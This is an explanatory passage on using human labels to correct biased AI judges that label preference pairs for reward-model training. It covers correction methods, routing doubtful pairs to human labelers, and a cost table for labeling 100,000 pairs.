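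A second test used a real but weak AI judge, Qwen3-1.7B, with a larger Qwen model standing in for people. The correction raised the win rate from 72.3% to 79.1%. Using the larger model's labels throughout gave 83.7%. The larger model also judged the final answers, so it may have favored a chatbot trained on its own preferences.

Li, Sun and colleagues tested a simpler correction on human-labeled pairs, where GPT-4 judged answers from chatbots trained on GPT models' answers. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly chose these chatbots' answers than wrongly rejected them. Telling GPT-4 to be fair barely changed this gap, which went from 17.8 to 18.3 points. Adjusting its scores with a separate set of pairs cut the gap to 7.3 points. This preliminary test covered only judging, with no training afterward, but the bias it measured was real.

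### What the correction assumes

The method treats the human labels as correct, so if the 500 people in the example also favored long answers, the correction would bring that bias back. In fields such as medicine and law, Lee and colleagues recommend using trained experts who follow strict policies as the standard.

The sample also has to represent the pairs used in training, which can be done by drawing it from them at random. If a developer reuses old human labels instead, Xia and colleagues' method weights each answer by its type's share of the AI-labeled data divided by that type's share of the human-labeled data. An answer type that makes up 30% of the AI-labeled data and 10% of the human-labeled data would get a weight of three. The method multiplies the weights of the two answers in a pair, so a pair with two such answers would get a weight of nine, and a handful of these pairs could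 dominate the correction. Weighting can't correct for a type of answer that never appears in the old labels.

The judge's verdicts on the sampled pairs must also come from the same model and prompt that labeled the rest.

Subtracting a loss can also cause a large model to overfit. Wherever people and the judge disagree in the sample, the model can keep lowering the corrected loss by becoming more certain of the human verdict, without learning anything general. Xia and colleagues rule this out in their theory by assuming that scores are bounded and the model isn't too flexible. In practice, the developer should set aside some human labels and stop training when the loss on those stops falling.

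### Sending hard cases to people

A correction adjusts for the judge's average errors but doesn't identify which labels are wrong. Routing is meant to find those labels so that people can replace them.

Xu and colleagues train a reward model on the AI labels and sort the pairs by how well its scores match each label. A label that conflicts with the scores doesn't fit the pattern of the other labels, so it is more likely to be wrong. They automatically reverse the labels that conflict most and send the next group to people to label. They then retrain the reward model, counting each human label four times and leaving out many of the doubtful AI labels, and repeat the process. With people labeling 6% of the pairs, the reward model's accuracy on conversations rose from 74.7% to 89.6%, measured against the cleaned human labels.

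*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) also uses human labels to guide the AI judge. It finds pairs where the reward model disagrees with human labels, then searches a large pool for up to eight pairs similar to each. AI judges label the new pairs with similar human-labeled examples in the prompt. Each human label therefore influences more AI labels, even when the human label is wrong.

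*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) confirms on two test sets that reward models more often misrank the pairs they are uncertain about. Its method sends those pairs to a stronger AI judge. This is cheaper than sending them to people, but the stronger judge may share the first judge's biases.

Routing doubtful pairs to people catches isolated mistakes much better than a consistent bias. If the judge nearly always prefers the longer answer, the reward model learns that pattern and predicts those labels with high confidence, so the pairs never reach a person. Suppose a judge gets 1,500 of 10,000 labels wrong, and people correct the 450 errors among the 1,000 pairs that look most doubtful. If most of the remaining 1,050 errors favor long answers, training can still amplify the bias toward length. Human labels on the random sample would reveal that bias.

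The developer should therefore keep the two sets of human labels apart. In this example, the judge is wrong on 45% of the routed pairs but only 15% of all pairs, so estimating its overall error rate from the routed pairs would give three times the true rate.

### What the human labels cost

Estimates of the saving from AI labels vary, but all are large. Lee and colleagues estimated that, at 2023 prices, an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label cost $0.67. Li, Xiao and colleagues paid ¥0.32 for GPT-3.5 to rank nine answers to a prompt. They estimated that human ranking would cost about ¥150, but at the ¥6.3 per pair they gave, comparing all 36 pairs of answers would cost ¥227.

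At the average prices paid for PRIMEAPE, a developer with 100,000 pairs would face roughly these costs:

| Work | Labels or calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge, every pair in both orders | 200,000 | $330 |
| Random human sample, 450 pairs for each of six types | 2,700 | $13,500 |
| Human labels for the most doubtful 6% of pairs | 6,000 | $30,000 |
| Human labels for every pair | 100,000 | $500,000 |

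The first three rows together cost about 9% as much as labeling everything by hand, and nearly all of that pays for human labelers. Having three people label each sampled pair would add $27,000, and experts would cost more. A developer who can't afford both kinds of human labeling should pay for the random sample first, because it can show whether the judge is accurate enough to make the routing worth paying for.
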